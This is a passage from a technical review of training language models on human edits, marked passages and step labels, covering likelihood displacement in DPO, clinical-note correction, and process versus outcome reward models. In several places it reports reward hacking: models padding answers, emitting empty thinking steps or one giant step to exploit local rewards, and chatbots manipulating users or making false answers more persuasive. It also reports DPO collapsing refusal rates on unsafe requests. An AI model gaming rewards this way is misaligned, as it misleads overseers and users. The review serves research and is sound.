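Doing SFT first and preference optimisation second worked best in both languages. The Russian figures overstate the benefit of SFT, because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and SFT taught it what the task was. The German model could already translate. It scored 97.0 after SFT, and preference optimisation added about half a point, a small but statistically significant gain. The human-edited translations also scored 97.0, so the final model did slightly better on this metric than the translations it learned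 from.

No person judged any of the translations. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop training, which could favour models that suit it. The two-stage models also did better on a different metric, MetricX, so this is probably not a serious problem. The more important limitation for our question is that no model was trained on human comparisons, so although the study shows how to get more out of edits, it can't show that edits work better than comparisons.

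### How DPO can make the better response less likely

When Berger and colleagues used IPO without SFT on the German data, the drafts became less likely, as intended, but so did the edited translations. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can happen because DPO and related methods control only the gap in likelihood between the two responses, as we saw with StalePO.

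Suppose a model writes "Take four tablets a day" with probability 20% and the corrected "Take two tablets a day" also with probability 20%. We train it with DPO to prefer the correction, with $\beta = 0.1$. Here are two possible results:

| | Corrected response | Draft | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 40% | 4% | 56% | 0.58 |
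| Result 2 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.58 |

The correction is ten times as likely as the draft in both results, so the loss is the same. But in the second result, the patient gets the corrected sentence half as often as before. Whether that matters depends on the other 89% of outputs. They could be harmless, such as "Take two tablets daily", or harmful, such as "Take eight tablets a day".

Edits seem especially exposed to this problem because a draft and its correction are so alike. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which studies artificial edits to clinical summaries, offers one explanation: when two summaries barely differ, DPO rewards many words in one while penalising the same words in the other. However, words before the first change, such as "Take", have the same probability in both responses, so the reward and penalty cancel exactly. Training on the pair therefore does not directly support "Take", and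 its probability can drift. Words after the change, such as "tablets", follow different text in the two responses, so the reward and penalty cancel only in part.

Razin and colleagues found a deeper cause, which operates even when each response is a single word. A language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Training it to prefer one word to another shifts it towards the difference between their vectors. If the words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including the meaning that made the preferred word right.

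We can see this with invented vectors of two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for how everyday the word is. Let "No" be (−3, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (3, 2). We want the model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the difference between them is (0, 2), which reflects only how everyday the words are. Training changes each word's score by the dot product of its vector and this difference, which is 2 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes". If the model started at 60% "No", 30% "Never" and 10% "Yes", it would end at about 45%, 0.4% and 55%, so training would have strengthened its preference for "No" over "Never" but also made "Yes" its most likely answer.

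Displacement also happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained three small models with DPO, each time on a single statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this did no harm because the probability went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes".

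They then tried to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. It already refused 74.4% of them, so both responses in a pair were usually refusals, one slightly better than the other. After DPO, the model refused only 33.4%. In a smaller model, Gemma 2B, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

It would be natural to conclude that pairs with a small edit distance are the dangerous ones, and earlier researchers had suggested this. When Razin and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, edit distance did not predict displacement. What did predict it was similarity inside the model. They add up the model's internal vectors over each response, giving $H_w$ for the better one and $H_l$ for the worse one, and calculate

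$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero for two identical responses and strongly negative when the sums point in different directions. The probability of the better response fell more on pairs with higher scores and rose on pairs with low scores. A short edit is therefore not necessarily harmful. But the responses in UltraFeedback were written separately, and even the closest pairs probably differ by more than one corrected dose, so the finding doesn't show that one-word edits are safe.

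### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which penalizes the model when the better response becomes less likely. With a weight of 0.2, the total loss in the tablet example is 1.01 before training, 0.77 for the first result and 1.05 for the second, so the second result is now worse than not training at all. Meta used this weight for Llama 3. The combined loss of Misra and colleagues works in the same way, and it turned DPO's failure on summaries into their best result. StalePO instead keeps one of the model's own responses from becoming less likely, since an old edited response may not be worth imitating.

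Another option is to discard pairs that are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. Both this filtering and adding an SFT term kept refusals from falling, but filtering raised them more. Meta also discarded pairs with similar responses, and trained only on pairs in which the annotator had called one response "better" or "significantly better".

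With edits, a similarity filter could throw out the pair that differs only in the number of tablets, which may be the most valuable one in the dataset because it isolates a dangerous error. If annotators mostly make small, precise corrections, the developer might have very little data left.

Changing the loss avoids this. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on stepwise edits could break down completely during training, and that APO-down worked better. APO-down is the first part of the StalePO loss without its later addition, so it tends, by design, to lower the probability of both responses.

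Training can also treat changed and unchanged words differently. Meta did this in a limited way by leaving formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, and including them had sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) applied the distinction to every word.

### Corrected clinical notes

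Yao and colleagues worked with Abridge, a company whose software records conversations between doctors and patients and drafts the notes. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts during their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The training set contained only 1,279 corrected summaries, from the notes of seven doctors.

Some of the corrections were small but important. In one note, a patient told the doctor they had had no more chest pain, but the software wrote "chest pain", and the editor changed it to "Denies chest pain". In another, "Fish oil" became "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day". On average, about 6% of the tokens differed between a draft and its correction. In a larger dataset, 46% differed between drafts and summaries that people had written independently.

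Their method, SALT, first aligns the two texts to find which words the editor kept, removed and added. It then trains the model to make kept and added words more likely and removed words less likely. If the model gives a removed word probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 10% and 2.3 when it is 90%.

The table compares SALT with SFT and DPO on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. ROUGE-1 and METEOR measure overlap with the corrected summaries. The last column shows how often training raised the corrected summary's score more than the draft's.

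| Training on the edits | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Correction gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.381 | 0.292 | 37% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.301 | 48% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.291 | 53% |
| SALT | 0.394 | 0.320 | 59% |

After SFT, the draft gained more than the correction in most cases, much as in the Russian translations. Yao and colleagues write that DPO did better than SFT, but it did slightly worse on ROUGE-1. SALT did best on all three measures. They think this is because SALT treats words separately, while DPO penalises the whole draft even though most of it was right.

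SALT still handles omissions poorly. When an editor adds "Denies" in front of "chest pain", SALT penalises nothing, because the editor removed nothing from the draft. It makes "Denies" more likely as the first word, but it also rewards the competing first word, "chest", because the editor kept it from the draft. A note that begins with "chest pain" has the opposite meaning.

The gains were also uneven. With SALT, a larger model produced 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed than it did with SFT, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. The results were better for medical terms, with 1% fewer of the removed ones and 7% more of the added ones. Privacy rules kept the researchers from showing the corrected notes to outside judges, so the evidence for these notes comes from automatic measures and GPT-4.

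This study is the clearest demonstration that edits from ordinary work can train a model, and that the loss function should suit those edits. It doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because Yao and colleagues trained the DPO models on the same edits as the others and had no comparisons between two of the model's own summaries.

### Edits that train a judge or an editor

Both responses in a comparison may be bad in creative writing too. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, therefore hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words each, written by three leading models. The writers made 8,035 edits, between seven and eight per paragraph on average, and sorted them into categories such as cliché, needless exposition and lack of detail. Editing each paragraph took about seven minutes and cost $4.

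Other writers generally preferred the human-edited paragraphs to those edited by a language model, and the model-edited paragraphs to the originals. This shows that experts can improve AI prose, but the study did not train a model on the edits.

In a follow-up study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs before and after editing, treating the edited version as the better one. They tested the models on 4,729 pairs of texts, most of which experts had judged. The best reward model agreed with the human choice 74% of the time. Leading language models did little better than guessing, partly because they favoured AI writing over human writing.

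A reward model could get some of these pairs right just by detecting which text sounds more like a machine. The researchers' last experiment reduces this concern because it compared only machine-generated revisions. They trained another model to edit paragraphs, had it produce several revisions, and used the reward model to rank them. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

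A reward model can learn to predict experts' comparisons from edits alone, using only 1,000 examples. This doesn't show that edits are better training data than comparisons, because the model was tested against a general-purpose reward model that had not specialised in literary writing. A fair test would use a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons by the same professional writers.

Training a model to imitate such edits directly can also be risky. In one example, the model wrote a vague scene about a father and daughter at a restaurant, and the writer added that the mother had died two years before. Inventing a detail like this improves a story, but a model that learned the habit from SFT might also add invented details to a medical note.

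Wang and colleagues used their 14,461 edited responses from HelpSteer3 to train an editing model. In their system, one model answers, a second criticizes the answer, and the editing model revises it. After SFT, the editing model left about 30% of responses unchanged, the copying problem mentioned earlier. The researchers then collected pairs in which a good edit was ranked above either a bad edit or an unchanged copy, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

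The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter model on two tests in which a language model judges the responses. AlpacaEval has easy questions and Arena Hard has difficult ones.

| Who criticizes and edits | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| The answering model itself | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, no criticism | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained critic and editor, SFT only | 64.4 | 86.4 |
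| Trained critic and editor, with reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

On easy questions, the model improved its own answers about as much without human edits as with them, which is why the missing control in CH-Wang's experiment matters. On difficult questions, only the systems with a trained critic did better than no editing, but the margins of error are about ±1.5 points, so even the gain from 85.0 to 87.0 is uncertain.

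Wang and colleagues also compared editing with selection. When the model wrote 16 responses and a reward model picked the best, it scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. When it wrote eight, revised each using more extensive criticism and then picked the best, it scored 91.0 with roughly the same computation. At least on this test, revising responses before selection seems to help more than picking from a larger pool.

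The edited answers can also train the answering model. SFT on answers that had gone through this process raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, without any editing of its outputs at the time of use. The process included selection by a reward model, which might account for part of the gain. SFT on the best of 16 unedited answers would have been the natural control.

Llama 3 is the largest known system to have learned from both edits and comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained the reward model on all of its preference data, including the triples of edited, chosen and rejected responses. The reward model then picked the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, so the edits also influenced training examples that no person had edited.

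Meta does not describe a test of what the editing step contributed. Its triples of edited, chosen and rejected responses are almost ideal for one, because the same annotator chose the response and edited it. Meta could have trained one reward model on the chosen and rejected responses and another on the edited and chosen ones, then compared them on new judgements and on responses with planted errors. Since editing takes extra time, a third reward model should get the additional comparisons that annotators could have made in that time.

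## Training experiments with labels on passages and reasoning steps

The labels in this section locate errors, as edits do, but don't correct them. Someone marks a passage as false, or a step in a calculation as wrong, and the model has to find the correction by itself. Experiments with such labels test whether a model learns more from local feedback than from a verdict on the whole response. A positive result supports one part of the case for edits, that locating errors helps, but doesn't show whether the replacement text is valuable.

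### Rewards for marked passages

Wu and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, with models that are now very old. They used questions that call for an answer of a few sentences, and supplied Wikipedia passages containing the facts. They first trained a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 answers written by people. Annotators then marked errors in the model's answers to 2,853 other questions, using three categories:

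- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that the Wikipedia passages contradict or don't support
- missing information

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category. The first judges every clause and the second every sentence, and both give +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they do. The third scores the completeness of the whole answer, since missing information has no location. During reinforcement learning, each reward arrives at the last word of the passage it concerns. The reward at word $t$ is

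$$r_t = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,T_j^k = t} w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to passage $j$, and $T_j^k$ is the position of that passage's last word. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term keeps the model close to its starting point. The training algorithm gives each word the most credit for rewards that follow soon after it, so a false sentence counts mainly against the words in it and just before it. With an ordinary reward model, a single score after the last word has to serve for the entire answer.

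For a competing model trained on comparisons, the same annotators judged all six pairs among four answers to each question. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15. In the marking task, annotators also had to edit each answer to fix the errors they had marked.

Those edits contributed to the result, so the experiment did not test marks alone. To train the completeness model, the researchers traced each clause of a corrected answer to the Wikipedia sentence it came from. They then ranked new answers by how well their sources matched those of the corrected answer.

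People judged the two trained models on 200 new questions:

| | Marks better | No difference | Comparisons better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The advantage in completeness, 39 wins to 19, is statistically clear, but an overall gap as large as 61 to 49 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The model trained on marks also made fewer factual errors. Training on comparisons reduced factual errors too, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

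Wu and colleagues suggest that specific questions are easier to judge than overall quality. Their completeness model predicted the right order of a pair 71% of the time, compared with 57% for their model of overall preferences, which had more than twice as many training pairs. This comparison favors the completeness model, though, because a program labelled its pairs by a fixed rule, which is presumably easier to learn than people's taste.

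A second experiment better isolates the effect of the feedback's location because the same program rated the toxicity of both models' text. One copy of GPT-2 received a single score at the end of its text, while the other received a score after each sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The researchers generated four continuations of each prompt, took the worst toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores. The average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with a score per sentence.

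Local rewards also give a model new ways to score well without improving. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the Wikipedia passages. When they removed the factual reward, the model gave short answers without support. For example, it wrote that raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia* had cost $2 billion, but according to the passages, that was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for the victims.

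Even together, the three rewards left some incentive to pad answers. A true but irrelevant sentence of one clause gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, so it adds 0.2 to the total. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but also less complete and less accurate.

In 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues used marked passages as instructions for a rewrite instead of as rewards. The other recent work in this section rewards reasoning steps, mostly in mathematics, where it is often possible to prove a passage wrong.

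### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose a patient takes two tablets twice a day for a week, and a model has to work out how many tablets she needs. It writes three steps:

| Step | Label based on the outcome | Label on the step |
|---|---|---|
| A week has 7 days. | right | right |
| Adding the tablets to the number of doses gives 2 + 2 = 4 tablets a day. | right | wrong |
| 7 × 4 = 28 tablets. | right | none |

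The second step should multiply the tablets by the doses. The answer is right only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. With three doses a day, the same method would give 35 tablets for the week, but the patient would need 42. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the faulty step. Process supervision rewards the first step and penalises the second. Labellers often stop at the first error, because it is hard to say what "right" means for a later step that builds on it.

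Outcome labels can also penalize correct steps. If another solution multiplies correctly in the second step but then writes 7 × 4 = 27, the wrong answer counts against all three steps.

The two kinds of label carry the same information when a solution is fully correct, but they differ when a solution contains an error. For a ten-step solution, an outcome label has two possible values, right or wrong, while the position of the first error has eleven, counting "no error".

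Developers use step labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. To score a whole solution, they usually multiply these probabilities. If the model gives our three steps 98%, 10% and 95%, the solution scores about 9%, so a correct solution should score much higher.

### Grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people check solutions with correct final answers for faulty steps. In each condition, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

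| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

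The researchers conclude that feedback on outcomes and feedback on the process lead to similar accuracy, but that training on outcomes alone leaves more faulty reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from models trained to imitate solutions written by people, which is closer to training on edited responses than to training on labels.

Only the last two rows directly compare step labels with outcome labels, and their results, 4.4% and 3.5%, differ by about two of the 200 right-answer solutions that raters checked per model. The outcome reward model also learned from far more solutions, 96 for each of about 7,000 problems, while people labelled the steps of only 1,560. Because so few solutions had step labels, the researchers started the process reward model from the outcome reward model, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

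The outcome reward model learned to check steps even though it was trained on outcome labels. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the correct answer and compare. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

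A step could be faulty even when its math was correct. In one solution about a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing, the model got the numbers right but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which would confuse a pupil.

### Harder problems and more labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from mathematics competitions. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step in each solution. They could see the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route.

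At first, when every step the model proposed was bad, labellers could write their own, which is a kind of edit. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, or in bad steps that needed constant supervision. The researchers then switched to labelling complete solutions. The early phase supplied only about 5% of the labels, and the researchers never tested whether the written steps were more useful than the labels.

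To get more from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer. Any such solution contains at least one mistake that the reward model missed. In a later simulation, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly sampled ones.

The process reward model then chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. It clearly beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse with more solutions, presumably because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly.

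The same models also chose among 100 solutions to questions from recent exams:

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Mathematics competitions | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

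The outcome reward model scored lower than a simple vote on three of the four exams. It was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, but they were a random sample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of label from the effect of how the solutions were chosen.

A smaller experiment by Lightman and colleagues separated the two by training a reward model on each of three kinds of label for the same solutions. The first kind marked the steps up to the first error. The second marked the whole solution as right only if every step was right. The third marked only whether the final answer was right. The large process reward model supplied the step labels and the whole-solution labels, because human labels would have cost too much.

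Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution verdicts and then final answers. The gap between the first two is the cleanest evidence that locating an error helps, because the same judge provided both kinds of label and they differed only in how much they revealed. The gap between whole-solution verdicts and final answers shows a separate benefit, which comes from not rewarding solutions like our tablet calculation.

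### Why the two results seem to differ

Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between step and outcome labels, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of supervision explains most of the difference between the two results. In their data, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. With more step labels, step supervision did better than outcome supervision.

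Problem difficulty probably matters too. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information. A right answer is also less reliable evidence of sound reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in each of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The table shows how many solutions contained a faulty step despite a correct final answer.

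| Source of the problems | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% |

On grade-school problems, a right answer almost guarantees right reasoning, so step labels add little. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, however, models reached about half of their right answers through a faulty step. Those models date from 2024, and the share may be lower for current ones. Still, the difference between easy and hard problems explains why the older study was unlikely to find much benefit from step labels.

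Even experts struggled to locate errors. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level training in mathematics and gave them reference solutions. They kept a solution only if three of up to five experts named the same first error, or all agreed that there was none. They discarded about 30%, mainly for lack of agreement. The first three experts had agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The benchmark therefore contains errors that experts can agree on, and a reward model might do worse on errors they disagree about.

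### Step labels without people

Step labels from people are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. Usually, a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

This method can approve a wrong step or reject a right one. In the tablet calculation, a model that continues from "4 tablets a day" will reach 28 every time, so the method approves the faulty step. On a hard problem, all the attempts may fail even after a good step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the method estimates the chance of reaching a right answer later, rather than whether the current step is right.

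The researchers worked on Alibaba's Qwen models and compared reward models trained on three kinds of step label. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a model can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. In the other test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right answer, averaged over seven sets of problems.

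| Source of the step labels | Solutions labelled | ProcessBench score | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (from Lightman and colleagues) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, but gave the lowest score for picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote did better than all three (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the second test, in which a reward model loses a point if it rejects a right answer because of a faulty step and gains it if it overlooks that step. Developers who tune reward models on this test may therefore teach them to judge the answer and ignore the steps. In four of the open process reward models that Zhang and colleagues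 examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in over 40% of solutions.

The researchers addressed this by keeping only solutions where repeated completion and a language model agreed on the location of the error. In an early trial, this left about 40% of the data. The 7-billion-parameter reward model they finally released scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, without any step labels from people. This shows that people are no longer the only good source of step labels. It doesn't show that machines label better, because the human labels covered only one set of problems and were applied to solutions by a different model.

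In a larger pair of reward models from the same team, the outcome version picked the right answer 68.9% of the time and the process version 69.3%. On ProcessBench, the outcome version scored 38.9 and the process version 78.3. This process reward model is therefore much more useful to an overseer who wants to know where the reasoning failed than to a developer who only wants right answers.

General models can also find errors without being trained on step labels for that task. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini to check each step, and it scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, higher than any of the process reward models.

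### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

If a program can check the final answer, a developer may not need a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way. A program compared the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran its code on test cases. The model earned an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The first version, R1-Zero, received no feedback on its reasoning steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

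DeepSeek tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Deciding whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. Finally, a model under training finds ways to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes a lot of resources. The company says its failed attempts don't prove that process rewards can't work.

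*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of the exploitation. One model learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem, because thinking steps earned rewards and solution steps risked penalties. Another learned to write everything as one very long step. In a third kind of failure, there were almost no steps. One remedy was to add a reward for a checkable final answer, but training could still collapse when process rewards had too much weight.

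These failures resemble the padding in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A local reward depends on how the text is divided, which the model controls.

Training on answers alone can also make a model harder for people to oversee. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. That reward is a crude form of process supervision, since it judges the reasoning's readability but not its correctness.

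### Results from 2026

Newer studies still find uses for step rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K. It got 63.7% of answers right when trained with step rewards and 53.8% when rewarded for the answer alone. However, a program judged the steps by comparing them with a reference solution, so a valid solution that took a different route could lose credit.

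According to the abstract, step rewards also improved reasoning, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions were logically sound after training on step rewards, compared with 40% after training on answers and 56% before any training. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps did best, with 60% of solutions sound, and got 61.1% of final answers right on the full test. These figures are only suggestive because they come from one small model and so few questions.

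*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that it helped to train on both outcomes and reasoning steps. Training on outcomes alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning, which works back from an observation to its likely explanation. Putting a fifth of the weight on the reasoning steps was enough to reverse this decline.

Other researchers are looking for more dependable sources of step labels:

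- *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates labels from formal planning problems, where a program knows which actions are allowed. Reward models trained with them became better at finding the first error, including in ordinary language.
- *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only natural language.
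- *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned judge with programmed checks on each step, since a model can game a judge that only predicts whether a step is right.

Good labels are still worth having. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new method beat an ordinary process reward model trained under the same conditions by 9.2% on ProcessBench. But the older Qwen reward model, which had far more step labels, remained the best overall, and a model trained on rough automatic labels did very badly. Since the Qwen labels came from machines, these results support careful step labels in general, not human ones in particular.

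### What carries over to prose

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists two requirements for a process reward model: reliable labels and a clear definition of a step. Even mathematical solutions don't always have clear steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models started a new paragraph every few words while others put several arguments in one paragraph, so they had a language model divide the solutions again before the experts saw them. Another method in the survey divides a solution according to the model's confidence.

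Benchmarks for finding faulty steps now extend beyond mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, mentions one that covers medicine, biology and code. But these benchmarks still concern chains of reasoning, in which each step supports the next, whereas a patient leaflet is mostly a list of separate facts.

This makes prose more work to label than calculations. Labellers can stop at the first error in a calculation because everything after it is in doubt, but they have to check all of a leaflet, since a wrong dose in the second sentence doesn't affect whether the storage temperature in the eighth is right.

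Omissions are also harder to tie to a specific passage or step. If a proof skips a necessary condition, an expert can mark the step that needed it, and Zheng and colleagues counted such gaps as errors. But a missing alcohol warning doesn't belong to any particular sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore used their completeness model to score whole answers and trained it on pairs of answers, much as with ordinary comparisons.

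The scores for separate passages also need to be combined into one, and both obvious methods affect how long a model's answers are. Adding the scores rewards harmless padding. Multiplying them, as is done with reasoning steps, favours short texts. If every sentence has a 95% chance of being right, a three-sentence text scores 86% and a ten-sentence text scores 60%, so a model could raise its score by dropping a true and necessary warning.

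Locating faults might still matter more in prose than in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that faulty reasoning usually spoils the answer to a mathematics problem, so rewarding right answers also encourages right steps. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the outcome that developers measure. A chatbot can raise user satisfaction by manipulating its users, and Wen and colleagues found that training for approval can make false answers more persuasive. Labels on individual statements would penalise a false claim even in a convincing response, provided the labeller notices the error.

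Checkable answers help less with prose. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but that this didn't extend well to long or open-ended writing. For general requests, the company went back to comparisons and trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model being trained could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer.

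How much labels help also depends on how readily the model can find the correction itself. Suppose a model writes "four tablets" 60% of the time, the correct "two tablets" 20% of the time and other wrong doses the remaining 20%. If negative labels halve the probability of "four" and the other answers gain in proportion to their original probabilities, "two" rises to 35%, and further training can continue from there. If "two" had started at only 1%, it would rise to less than 2%, and most of the probability would go to other wrong doses. In mathematics, a model can often find the right step by trying again. It can't discover a hospital's dosing rule that way, so someone has to write the rule into the text.
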